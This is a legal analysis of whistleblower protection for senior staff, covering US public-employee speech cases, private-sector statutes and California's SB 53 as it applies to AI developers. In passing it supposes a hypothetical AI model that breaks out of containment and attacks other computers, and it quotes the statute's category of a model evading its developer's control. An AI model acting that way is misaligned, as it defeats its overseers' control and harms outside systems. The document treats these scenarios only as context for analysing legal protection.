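A policymaking title doesn't by itself determine whether a government may dismiss an employee. *Kathleen Hagan, et al v. Patrick Quinn, et al* (Hamilton, 2017) repeats two examples from *Branti*. A football coach at a state university makes policy of a sort, but his political party is irrelevant to coaching. An election judge's party does matter if state law requires one judge from each party at every polling place, even though she makes no policy.

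Lower courts have applied the exception to many posts. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, looks for "meaningful input into government decisionmaking" on issues open to principled disagreement. It considers the powers of the post, even if its holder never uses them. It has treated an elementary school principal, the head of an accounting bureau and a local health inspector as policymakers.

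In *Jay Embry v. City of Calumet City*, Flaum (2012) applied the exception to a commissioner of streets. Embry supervised forty people and prepared a $4 million budget. He had backed the mayor during a split in her faction, and the aldermen on the other side refused to confirm him as head of a newly merged department. The court held that they could reject him for purely political reasons, because he helped shape the city's road policy.

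For technical staff, the most important limit is that the post must involve political as well as professional judgement. Hamilton quotes an earlier opinion about a doctor who runs a county hospital and has to decide whether its physicians may assist suicides. That decision is hard to classify as one or the other. Decisions made by the head of a government AI testing team would be hard to classify for the same reason. Measuring whether a model can help someone make a weapon is professional work, but deciding how much help is tolerable looks more like political judgement.

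### How the appeals courts disagree

The Supreme Court has not decided which precedents apply when a government dismisses a policymaking employee for something she said and nobody claims that her party was the reason. Under *Pickering*, a judge would weigh her speech against the employer's interests. *Elrod* and *Branti* suggest that the employer was entitled to her loyalty. Her chances of successfully challenging the dismissal therefore depend on where she works.

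| Appeals court | Some of its states | What a policymaking post does to her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit | Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin | Usually defeats it if she spoke about politics or policy, or criticised superiors on a public matter |
| Sixth Circuit | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio | Creates a presumption for the employer, which is close to conclusive, if she spoke about politics or policy |
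| Second Circuit | Connecticut, New York, Vermont | Counts heavily for the employer in the *Pickering* balance |
| Fifth Circuit | Louisiana, Mississippi, Texas | Counts heavily for the employer in a combined balance |
| Eighth Circuit | Arkansas, Minnesota, Missouri | Counts as one factor, unless the employer dismissed her over party affiliation |
| Eleventh Circuit | Alabama, Florida, Georgia | Gives individual officials a good chance of immunity if she spoke about policy |

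In *Wilbur v. Mahan* (1993), a deputy sheriff ran for election against his own boss, who then changed the office rules so that any such candidate could be put on unpaid leave. The Seventh Circuit thought it would be strange to give more protection to a policymaker who openly attacks his superior than to one who serves loyally but belongs to the wrong party. It later applied this reasoning to a county controller who had spoken out against the county's health-care policy.

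The court went further in *Hagan*. Illinois had passed a law ending the six-year terms of the arbitrators who decide workers' compensation claims. Several arbitrators sued, arguing that the law took away their jobs without due process, and the governor did not reappoint them. Hamilton assumed that the lawsuit was the only reason they were not reappointed. The arbitrators still lost, because they were policymakers and had criticised their superiors' policy on a public matter. The court calls this rule the "policymaker corollary" to *Pickering*. Under it, judges need not examine the facts of each case.

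The Sixth Circuit reaches a similar result by presuming that the *Pickering* balance favours the employer. In *Rose v. Stephens* (2002), a case about the head of Kentucky's state police, the court held that a government may dismiss a policymaking or confidential employee for speech related to politics or policy. State Bar of Michigan's *Gaines v. Cross* (2026) summarises a February 2026 decision that shows how broadly this rule can apply.

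Jacqueline Gaines was a magistrate in an Ohio domestic relations court. She ran for a vacancy on its bench against another magistrate, who was also the court's administrator. Her campaign mail contrasted their work schedules, belittled her rival's duties and questioned her competence. Gaines lost the primary. When she returned to work, the administrative judge, Denise Cross, dismissed her.

The Sixth Circuit ruled for Cross, reasoning that an attack on the rival was also an attack on Cross's policies, because Cross had assigned the rival's duties and kept her in her job. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Magistrate Fails to Revive Campaign Speech Suit on Appeal* (2026), the court called the speech "inextricably bound up in the policies of the court". Gaines had also asked for strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but the court held that it does not apply to policymaking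 employees. The result is understandable, since Gaines had campaigned against a colleague she would have to go on working with. The reasoning is more worrying, because nearly any complaint about a colleague implies that somebody was wrong to keep that colleague.

In a case about a police commissioner in Yonkers, New York, the Second Circuit said that policymaking status is "very significant in the Pickering balance, but not conclusive". The court reasoned that a senior person who speaks out disrupts a workplace more than a junior person does. It also warned that someone in an extremely confidential or highly placed advisory post is unlikely to win. Syfert's *Mcevoy v. Spencer* (1997), a legal database's page on the decision, collects later quotations from it.

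The Fifth Circuit also balances the employee's interests against the employer's, and gives the employer's more weight when the employee is a policymaker. *Kinsey v. Salado Independent School District* (1992) upheld a school board's suspension of a superintendent who had supported the losing side in a board election. *Vojvodich v. Lopez* (1995) describes a range of cases, from those about only speech to those about only political affiliation, and treats policymakers as easier to dismiss across the whole range. In *Gentry v. Lowndes County* (2003), the court applied the political-loyalty exception to a county road manager.

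In *Hinshaw v. Smith* (2006), the Eighth Circuit said it would "hesitate to expand" the political-loyalty exception to cases where nobody alleges that party affiliation was the reason for the dismissal. The Eleventh Circuit quoted this in *Leslie v. Hancock County Board of Education* (2013) when it reviewed the disagreement between the courts. It then ruled for the individual board members because no clearly established law stopped them from dismissing a policymaking employee for speaking about policy.

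These differences are probably smaller than they look for a governor's closest advisers, who would lose almost anywhere. They matter more for someone like a deputy commissioner or a head of testing. The courts dismissed *Hagan* and *Gaines* on the complaint alone, so neither employer had to show that the speech had disrupted anything. A court that applies *Pickering* considers how much disruption there was and whether it justifies the punishment.

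The best argument for the Seventh Circuit's approach is that elected officials should know in advance whom they can dismiss. But that advantage depends on a clear rule, and the Seventh Circuit now admits that its cases are "not a model of clarity".

### Criticism of policy and reports of misconduct

*Wilbur*, *Hagan* and *Gaines* all concerned speech about policy or campaigns. A report that a superior has broken the law or hidden a danger is different, because a cover-up is not a policy that voters have chosen. Such a report is also the kind of speech that whistleblower laws exist to protect.

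The Seventh Circuit has sometimes recognised the difference. Flaum wrote in *Embry* that even policymaking employees keep "a minimal level of First Amendment protection". The government can dismiss such an employee for speech on a public matter unrelated to her political affiliation or policy views only if its interests outweigh hers under *Pickering*. This did not help Embry, because the only speech he could point to was his support for the mayor.

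The plaintiff in *Marshall v. Porter County Plan Commission* (1994) was the commission's executive secretary. Her employers dismissed her after she raised concerns about a building inspector's fraudulent expense claims. The court assumed that she was a policymaker but upheld a jury's verdict for her, because her politics had played no part in the dismissal.

Later cases weakened *Marshall*. Within a year, another panel described *Marshall*'s discussion of policymakers as dicta, remarks that were not needed for the decision and do not bind later judges. The corollary also came to cover speech that is "critical of superiors or their stated policies". Because of the word "or", it can cover a report that a superior took a bribe, even if the report has nothing to do with policy. In *Hagan*, the court treated the arbitrators' lawsuit as political speech even though they had accused the governor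 of violating the Constitution.

James March asked the Seventh Circuit to settle the question. He was the town administrator of Grand Chute, Wisconsin, its most senior unelected official, and he conceded that he was a policymaker. In 2021, a new faction took control of the town board after campaigning against the town's special taxes on property owners for public works. One of the faction's leaders, Ronald Wolff, faced more than $285,000 in these taxes and was suing the town over them.

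An agent from the Wisconsin Department of Justice began investigating Wolff and interviewed March more than once. March told the agent that Wolff might not live in the town, and that Wolff's landscaping company had bid for town work while Wolff sat on the board. He added that a legal exemption might allow the contract. The board learned that March had spoken to investigators but not what he had said. In May 2023 it voted four to one to dismiss March. Prosecutors later charged Wolff over the contract, and a jury acquitted him.

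March's lawyers, Fox, Kloth and colleagues (2025), argued in *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellant James March* that his answers did not criticize policy. The rules on residence and conflicts of interest apply to every board member, whatever the member's politics, and March had not told the agent that he opposed the board's plans for the special taxes. The lawyers also argued that the exception exists so that officials can carry out the policies people voted for, and that people do not vote for corruption. They noted that the Supreme Court applied the ordinary speech test in *Lane* without considering the exception, although Lane was probably a policymaker too. They added that senior officials are often best placed to see corruption.

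These are good arguments, and they have support elsewhere. Fox and colleagues quote a 2024 Eighth Circuit decision in which the court, borrowing from an older Fifth Circuit case, called it absurd to let corrupt officials punish subordinates who speak out.

On 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit still ruled against March, without deciding whether the dismissal was constitutional. It gave the board members qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The court found that its own cases did not make clear how political a policymaker's speech must be before she can lose her job for it, or whether the employer has to know what she said.

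The court thought the board members could reasonably guess that March had criticised their policies. Investigators had questioned them about the tax lawsuits and about threats to dismiss town staff, both part of the faction's programme. The court also took into account that a political rival had prompted the investigation.

March was not an ideal person to test the rule. It emerged during the litigation that he had called Wolff "unhinged" to the agent and sent friendly texts to the faction's main opponent on the board. But the court's reasoning would also apply to a more neutral witness. Criminal investigations are usually confidential, so an employer will often know that an official has talked to investigators without knowing what she told them. If the employer may then guess that she was disloyal, the confidentiality of the investigation harms her.

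The town itself could not claim immunity, but March had not argued the theory needed to hold it liable. The court cited five of its own earlier cases in which difficult claims of this kind had also ended in immunity. Each such ruling leaves the law unclear, so the next official can rely on the same uncertainty.

### A deputy commissioner's report in three courts

In a hypothetical case, an inspector at a state transport department finds that a busy bridge may collapse, and the commissioner removes the finding from a public report. The deputy commissioner tells an investigator from the state attorney general's office. The commissioner finds out exactly what she said and dismisses her for it. Everyone agrees that she held a policymaking post.

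All three courts would first apply *Garcetti*. If she had only written an internal memo about the bridge, as her job required, she would have no constitutional claim in any of them. The same is true if her duties included passing inspection results to the attorney general. Suppose her duties did not include this, and she spoke to the investigator as a citizen.

In the Seventh Circuit, she would rely on *Embry* and *Marshall*. Hiding an inspection result is not a policy that anyone voted for, so she should keep her minimal protection and the court should apply the *Pickering* balance. The commissioner would reply that she had criticised a superior about a public matter, which is all the wording in *Hagan* requires. Her case is stronger than March's because the commissioner knew what she had said and had no reason to suspect a political attack. But the court said in *March* that *Marshall*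 does not clearly establish a right for policymakers to report abuse of office, so the commissioner would have a strong claim to immunity from damages.

The Sixth Circuit would ask whether her report related to politics or policy. She would argue that it described a concealed fact. But in *Gaines*, the court found a policy decision behind criticism of a colleague's competence. A judge who followed that reasoning could find one here in the commissioner's decision about what the department should publish. She would then lose before anyone heard evidence about the bridge. A judge could reasonably limit *Gaines* to campaign speech, but the employee could not count on that.

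The deputy would probably do best in the Second Circuit. Her rank would count heavily against her, since a commissioner and a deputy who no longer trust each other will struggle to run a department. Her report concerned a danger to people's lives, which would count in her favor. The court would also have to consider how much disruption the report caused, but it should give little weight to any that came from exposing the commissioner's concealment.

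Her position would be worse if she had also told the investigator that the state spends too much on new roads and too little on repairs, which is a view about policy. The Seventh Circuit has not settled what happens when a policymaker mixes political complaints with a report of misconduct. The commissioner could say that he dismissed her for the complaint about spending, so she would be wise to confine her report to the inspection.

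A legislature can give senior officials more protection than the First Amendment does, so a state whistleblower statute might protect a policymaking employee even if the Constitution does not. The arbitrators in *Hagan* also sued under an Illinois ethics law, and the Seventh Circuit left the state courts to decide whether that law protected policymakers.

### Private developers

The First Amendment does not apply when a private AI developer dismisses its head of safety, because the company is not exercising state power. Wolff's claim that March set him up for prosecution failed partly for the same reason, since March had not used any state power to bring the charges. These cases apply directly to people who test AI systems for a government, but people who work for a developer must rely on statutes and contracts.

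Only some of the courts' reasoning applies to companies. The argument in *Elrod* depends on elections, and voters don't choose a company's chief executive or her plans for a model. The Second Circuit's point about disruption applies to any workplace, including a company, where a chief executive must be able to work with her vice presidents.

An exception for speech "critical of superiors", a phrase the Seventh Circuit has had trouble with, would be too broad for a legislature that wanted only to let developers dismiss senior staff over disagreements about strategy. A chief scientist who reports that the company hid a dangerous test result necessarily criticises whoever hid it, and that person is likely to be her superior. The exception would therefore remove protection from most of the reports the statute was meant to encourage. Section 2302 is a better model because its exclusion for policy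 disagreements does not cover reports of lawbreaking or specific dangers.

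## How does general US private-sector law treat managers, officers and directors?

Most private-sector whistleblower laws in the United States have no equivalent of section 2302's exclusion for policymaking posts. They protect employees, and managers and officers are usually employees. When senior staff do lose protection over their rank, it is usually because they fall outside the legal definition of an employee, or because a court decides that reporting the problem was already part of their job.

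### California's general whistleblower law

A dismissed vice president for safety would first consider a claim under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. The text on FindLaw has no exception for managers or officers, so a chief scientist would have the same claim as a receptionist who made the same report.

The statute also protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This is especially important for a head of safety, whose job includes reporting risks. If California applied the *Garcetti* rule to companies, the vice president's objection to her chief executive would have no protection.

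Senior staff often warn a chief executive about something he already knows. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a bartender complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. The California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. So if a vice president warns a chief executive about test results he has already read, he can't defeat her claim by saying she told him nothing new.

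Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she "may disclose" information, so an officer would still be protected if the chief executive dismissed her the day before she posted her letter. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law, such as an officer who refuses to sign an unlawful safety statement.

Only the board has authority over a chief executive. Section 1102.5 covers reports to "a person with authority over the employee" and does not require that person to be an employee. A chief executive's report to an outside director is therefore probably protected, although a report made by the outside director would not be.

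The vice president's main difficulty is still that running a dangerous model inside the company may not be illegal. She would be in a better position if the model had reached another company's computers. Unauthorised access to computers can be a crime, and she might reasonably believe that her employer had committed one, although it is unclear how that law applies when a model acts without instructions. SB 53 protects some safety staff in some cases where no law has been broken.

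The vice president also risks losing protection if she reveals confidential information. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. If she attached detailed test results to her letter, the company could say it dismissed her for revealing trade secrets. A general counsel who disclosed legal advice would have the same problem. This exception doesn't mention rank, but senior people tend to know more of both kinds of secret. The vice president would be safer if she described the danger without explaining how the model works.

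### When an officer or director is an employee

A vice president is clearly an employee, but it is less clear whether a board member or a founder who controls most of the company's votes is one.

The leading federal case is the Supreme Court's *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates, P. C. v. Wells* (2003). Deborah Wells, a bookkeeper, sued a medical clinic for disability discrimination after it ended her employment. The federal disability law applied only to businesses with at least fifteen employees, and the clinic reached that number only if its four doctors counted as employees. The doctors owned the clinic and made up its board, but they also drew salaries and saw patients.

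The Court held that the main consideration is control. It adopted six factors from the agency that enforces the federal discrimination laws. The table applies the factors to three people at a hypothetical developer.

| Factor | Vice president for safety | Founder and chief executive with most of the votes | Outside director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company hire or fire the person, or set rules for the work? | Yes | On paper, but he can replace the board | No |
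| Does it supervise the work? | Yes | Barely | No |
| Does the person report to someone higher? | Yes, the chief executive | To a board he controls | No |
| How much can the person influence the company? | Somewhat | Decisively | By one vote among several |
| Did both sides intend employment? | Yes | Perhaps, if he has a contract | No |
| Does the person share in profits, losses and liabilities? | A little, through shares | Heavily | A little, if she holds shares |

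No single factor decides whether someone is an employee. The vice president is plainly an employee and the outside director is not. The founder looks more like the employer, even if he has signed an employment agreement. The Court warned against relying on the name of a document or on a person's title, and gave "vice president" as one example of a title. A developer therefore could not put its researchers outside the law by calling them all partners.

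Most chief executives do not control their boards. A chief executive whom the board can fire is probably an employee, and could bring a whistleblower claim if the board fired them for making a protected disclosure.

*Clackamas* is a discrimination case, and California's courts do not have to follow it when interpreting the state's Labor Code. But many whistleblower statutes also define "employee" barely or not at all, which gives courts a reason to use the same factors. The factors may help some people who aren't formally employees. The Institute for Law & AI reports that frontier companies hire contractors for important roles, including management, and thinks those who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue they are employees.

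The government justified the control test by arguing that it excludes the people "most able to control the firm's practices", who are therefore least vulnerable to mistreatment. Justice Ginsburg quoted this in her dissent and accepted that the test has that effect, but she objected that a bookkeeper should not lose her protection because of how the doctors had arranged their ownership. She also pointed out that highly placed staff still serve the company even if nobody directs their daily work.

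The government's reasoning makes sense for a founder with most of the votes, who can order his staff to stop using a model he thinks is dangerous. It works badly for an outside director whom the rest of the board has outvoted, because she can't stop the company from using the model, and whoever appointed her may replace her if she tells a regulator.

A chief scientist who also sits on the board is an employee as chief scientist but usually not as a director. If the company removed her from the board after she made a disclosure but left her job and salary unchanged, employment law might give her no remedy.

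### Sarbanes-Oxley and the general counsel of Bio-Rad

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after a series of corporate accounting scandals. According to a Supreme Court opinion, Congress saw the lack of whistleblower protection as "a significant deficiency" because employees are often the only firsthand witnesses to a complex fraud. This is an argument for protecting senior staff, since a finance director may see the whole scheme when a junior accountant sees only one false entry.

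The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no seniority exclusion. It protects "an employee", according to the text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, published by OSHA, the federal agency that receives complaints under the Act. The word "officer" appears only in the list of people who may not retaliate. This is a weak basis for any argument a company might make that officers aren't protected, because "employee" appears in the same list.

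The Act mainly covers publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries, and it protects reports of fraud and of violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. The report must go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate, so the hypothetical vice president's letter to a state attorney general would not count. Her objection to the chief executive might count if the company were publicly traded and she had told him it was deceiving its shareholders about whether it could contain the model.

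Under Sarbanes-Oxley, no agreement can waive an employee's whistleblower rights or force them to take a future claim to private arbitration. This is valuable to executives, whose contracts often include arbitration clauses and whose shares give a company leverage over them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, departing OpenAI staff once had to promise never to criticise the company in order to keep their vested shares. OpenAI apologised after the terms became public in 2024 and promised to drop them from future contracts.

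The Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) shows how a very senior employee can fare under these laws. Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad, which sells medical and scientific products. An outside lawyer had already found evidence that Bio-Rad staff were paying bribes in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia, and Wadler came to suspect the same in China. He had trouble getting sales documents. When he obtained about 160 sets, roughly 30 percent fit a colleague's account of salesmen padding shipments with free products.

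In February 2013, Wadler sent a memo to the board's audit committee. He wrote that he had not raised its concerns with senior managers first because they must have known about the practices. The committee's chairman told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, about the memo on 20 February. Two days later, Schwartz told the head of human resources that Wadler had "been acting a little bizarre lately" and that he might put him on leave. By March, Schwartz wanted Wadler gone but thought he had to keep him until the company had settled with the government over the other countries.

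The board hired a law firm, which reported on 4 June that it had found no evidence of bribery in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later. Bio-Rad eventually paid the government $55 million over its conduct in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia, but nothing over China.

Bio-Rad told the jury that Wadler had performed badly and got on poorly with management, and that he wrote the memo to protect his job. In 2017 the jury sided with Wadler and awarded him $2.96 million for lost earnings and $5 million in punitive damages. The judge doubled the lost-earnings award under another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, bringing the total to nearly $11 million before interest.

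The appeals court left him with about $8 million, a figure that Willkie (2019), a law firm, also gives. The outcome of each claim was different:

- The judges set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that the federal anti-bribery statute counts as a "rule or regulation" of the SEC. They did not rule against Wadler on this claim, and left the trial judge to decide whether to hold a new trial.
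- They reversed the Dodd-Frank verdict because Wadler had reported only inside the company.
- They upheld the verdict under California's court-made rule against dismissals that violate public policy, including the $5 million in punitive damages.

Wadler's two losses resulted from the legal subject of his memo and the people he sent it to, not from his rank.

Wadler's seniority did affect how the court judged his belief. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a court considers what would seem reasonable to someone "with the same training and experience". Bio-Rad argued that no general counsel could reasonably have believed what Wadler wrote. An expert can lose a case that a novice would win, because the expert should know better. A head of safety who misread a routine test and reported a danger could lose for the same reason.

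However, the Ninth Circuit did not set the standard very high. It thought a jury could find Wadler's belief reasonable even though the later investigation found no violation. He did not have to investigate before reporting, especially when he was telling the board that senior managers might be involved. This is encouraging for a head of safety, who may have to warn a board before her evidence is complete.

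### Dodd-Frank and rewards for senior insiders

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay for employees who suffer retaliation. It also created a programme in which the SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case.

In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. A property company dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not gone to the SEC, so he had no Dodd-Frank claim, and he had missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The decision came while Bio-Rad's appeal was pending, and the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc.*, removing the doubling from Wadler's award.

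Under the SEC's rules, a person now becomes a whistleblower by giving the SEC written information about a possible violation, and she must do so before the employer retaliates (SEC, *Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections*, 2021).

A whistleblower's rank can affect whether she qualifies for an SEC award. The SEC pays only for information that comes from a person's own knowledge or analysis. Rule 21F-4 (eCFR, *Other definitions*) excludes information that an officer or director has because someone told her about alleged misconduct, or because she learned it through the company's procedures for handling possible violations. The rule is stricter for staff whose main work is compliance or internal audit, and excludes anything they learn because of that work.

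An officer can still earn a reward for reporting something she saw herself. For example, a finance director who watches the chief executive alter the accounts is not subject to the restriction, because she did not learn of it through someone else's allegation. She would be subject to it if she had read about the alteration in a hotline report.

The restriction has three exceptions:

- She reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to stop conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
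- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor, the audit committee or the chief legal or compliance officer, or since she learned the information in circumstances suggesting that they already knew.

These exceptions do not apply to the rule's separate limits on information that lawyers learn from privileged communications or from representing a client. A general counsel who waits 120 days may still receive no award, unless the rules on lawyers' conduct allow her to disclose the information.

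An officer who cannot claim a reward may still have full protection against retaliation. FindLaw's *Whistleblower status, award eligibility, confidentiality, and retaliation protections* gives the SEC's rule, which does not require an employee to satisfy Rule 21F-4 to qualify for that protection. For example, an officer who writes to the SEC on the day she reads a hotline report may get no money, but the company cannot legally dismiss her for writing.

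Under the two rules, writing to the SEC early may be the safest choice for an officer's job but lose her the reward. Suppose she learns about a fraud from the hotline on 1 March and tells the audit committee the same day. If neither of the other exceptions applies, she must wait until 29 June to write to the SEC and keep her chance of a reward. If the company dismisses her in April, before she has written, she has no Dodd-Frank claim and would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley or state law.

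The restriction exists mainly to protect companies' own systems for finding misconduct. Without it, a compliance officer could collect her colleagues' reports and take them to the government for a reward before the company had a chance to act. That is a sensible reason to limit payments, including payments to a developer's safety team, but not to let a company punish whistleblowers. The 120-day wait would also be too long for AI, since a developer can finish testing a model and release it in much less time, and the exception for urgent harm covers only financial injury and damage to property.

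### The manager rule

Some courts have created their own job-duties rule for private employers, which lawyers call the manager rule. It comes from *McKenzie v. Renberg's Inc.* (1996), a decision of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver.

Jo McKenzie was personnel director of a clothing retailer in Oklahoma, and her job included checking that the company followed wage and hour laws. She told the company's lawyer that the company might be breaking overtime rules, and it dismissed her about two weeks later. The court held that the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, did not protect her report because she had made it as part of her job. To gain protection, she would have had to step outside her role of representing the company, for example by threatening a claim against it or helping other employees to assert their rights.

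The rule is meant to give the employer fair notice of a dispute. A personnel director regularly points out legal problems, and a company could not easily tell which of her memos were routine advice and which began a dispute. The court also did not want every dismissal of a compliance manager to become a retaliation case.

In *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), the Fourth Circuit rejected the rule under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Neil DeMasters advised staff of a hospital group on personal and workplace problems. When a colleague told him about being sexually harassed by a manager, DeMasters helped the colleague complain and later told human resources that it was handling the matter badly. After the colleague sued and settled, the company fired DeMasters, partly for not taking its side.

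The court allowed his claim to proceed because Title VII protects anyone who has "opposed" unlawful discrimination, with no exception for people whose job is to oppose it. The court also reasoned that the rule would remove protection from the employees best placed to address discrimination. The Eleventh Circuit also rejected the rule under Title VII in *Patterson v. Georgia Pacific, LLC* (2022). The wage law protects an employee who has "filed any complaint", which is narrower than "opposed", so *McKenzie* can remain good law despite these decisions.

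*DeMasters* is a much better model for AI safety than the manager rule. Under the manager rule, the vice president's first warning to her chief executive would be unprotected because giving it was part of her job. She would gain protection only by taking a position against her employer, so, as under *Garcetti*, she would have a reason to report outside the company before warning her boss.

The worry about notice is reasonable, but the test for causation can deal with most of it. As with the federal investigators under section 2302, timing alone would prove little for a head of safety who often writes critical memos. She would need other evidence, such as a message from the chief executive complaining about a particular memo. The company could also show that it would have dismissed her anyway because her tests were careless. California's legislature avoided the dispute by addressing job duties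 in section 1102.5. Judges have to choose between *McKenzie* and *DeMasters* where a statute doesn't address job duties.

### Supervisors under labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 contains the clearest exclusion of managers in private-sector law. The Act lets employees join unions, bargain collectively and, even without a union, act together over their working conditions. If several engineers jointly refuse to share an office with faulty equipment, for example, the company generally may not dismiss them for it.

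In 1947, the Supreme Court held that factory foremen counted as employees under the National Labor Relations Act and could form unions. Congress reversed the decision that year by excluding supervisors from the Act's definition of employees. Supervisors have authority to take, or effectively recommend, at least one of a list of actions, such as hiring, dismissing, assigning or disciplining other employees. They must use independent judgement and act in the employer's interest. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974), the Court held that the Act also excludes "managerial employees", who shape the company's policies and put them into effect.

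The Act would exclude almost all senior staff at an AI developer. A head of safety who assigns work and recommends dismissals is a supervisor. A chief scientist with no team may still be a managerial employee if she helps decide what the company builds. If she and five junior researchers signed a joint letter about their working conditions, the Act could protect the researchers but not her. If the letter were about dangers to the public, the Act might protect none of them, because it deals with employees' own interests at work.

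Congress excluded supervisors from the National Labor Relations Act to prevent divided loyalty in bargaining. A foreman who belonged to the workers' union might have to discipline its members and then strike beside them. This concern has little to do with a report that a model is dangerous. A vice president who gives test results to the attorney general is not negotiating over anyone's pay. The exclusion does not affect her rights under section 1102.5 or Sarbanes-Oxley.

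Labour law protects supervisors in some cases. In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), the National Labor Relations Board confirmed that an employer may not dismiss a supervisor for testifying in the Board's proceedings or for refusing to break the National Labor Relations Act, which the Board enforces. Supervisors have no right to organise under the Act, but the Board reasoned that dismissing them for these reasons would interfere with the rights of the employees the Act does cover. A similar argument applies to senior staff who report dangers, since the law would protect them mainly for the sake of the people a dangerous model could harm.

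## Do American AI laws protect senior staff?

California's SB 53 contains whistleblower rules written for AI developers, and it does not exclude senior staff. They can report a violation of the law on the same terms as everyone else at the company. However, SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law only when they come from "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A head of safety qualifies, but a chief executive or a vice president for products may not.

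A bill in Congress would protect more people, and New York relies on its general whistleblower law.

### Violations and catastrophic risks

SB 53's ban on retaliation applies to every "frontier developer", which the enacted text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. More companies have probably crossed both thresholds since.

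At the first level of protection, any employee may report a violation under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 gave employees several new violations to report:

- A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
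- A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and must then follow it.
- A large developer must also send the Office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

The duty to follow the framework could be the most useful of these to senior staff. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. If the hypothetical vice president's employer promised to test every model's containment before its engineers used the model daily, and then skipped the tests, it would violate state law. Both the vice president and a finance chief who knew about the violation could report it. A company can limit this exposure by making vague promises, although the framework must address ten listed topics.

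If the company has kept all its promises and told no lies, the vice president needs the second level. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must also be foreseeable, and the incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

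- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The vice president's model broke out of its containment and attacked other systems, so it fits the third description and probably the second. The casualty threshold is harder to meet. If the model broke into an ordinary office server during a test, she may not have reasonable cause to expect fifty casualties. A test in which it reached the controls of a power grid would be much better evidence, and her letter should explain how an attack could hurt people. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a threshold so hard to calculate will discourage reports, and points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not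 count.

An attack that caused a billion dollars in damage but hurt nobody might not count either. It could meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the employee must also believe there is a danger to public health or safety. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a head of safety who objected to a lawful military use of a model could not rely on the second level.

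SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger arising from a foreseeable risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. It based this on the definition of a "critical safety incident", most of which does require actual harm. But that definition helps determine who is a covered employee, rather than what they may report.

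### Whom a senior employee can tell

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there. A head of safety who warned the Office about a danger that involved no violation of law would apparently have no protection. She would also have none for telling a journalist, or for warning another company that her employer's model might attack it.

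As under section 1102.5, a chief executive's report to her board should count. A letter to one director is riskier, because directors normally exercise their authority together. It would be safer to write to the whole board, or to a committee with power over safety. She could also tell her head of safety, who is a covered employee and presumably has authority to investigate. But the head of safety depends on her for a job.

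SB 53 seems to give a covered employee more freedom to use confidential material than section 1102.5 does. Its protection for reports of catastrophic risk has no exception for trade secrets, and it forbids contracts that would prevent a covered employee from making them. If the vice president attached her team's test results to her letter and the company said it dismissed her for revealing secrets, these provisions would be her best answer. The company could still sue her under trade-secret law, so she should send only what the attorney general needs to understand the danger.

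Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter standard. According to the Institute for Law & AI, if an employee reports honestly but on weak grounds, and the company works out who she is and punishes her, she has no claim under this part of SB 53.

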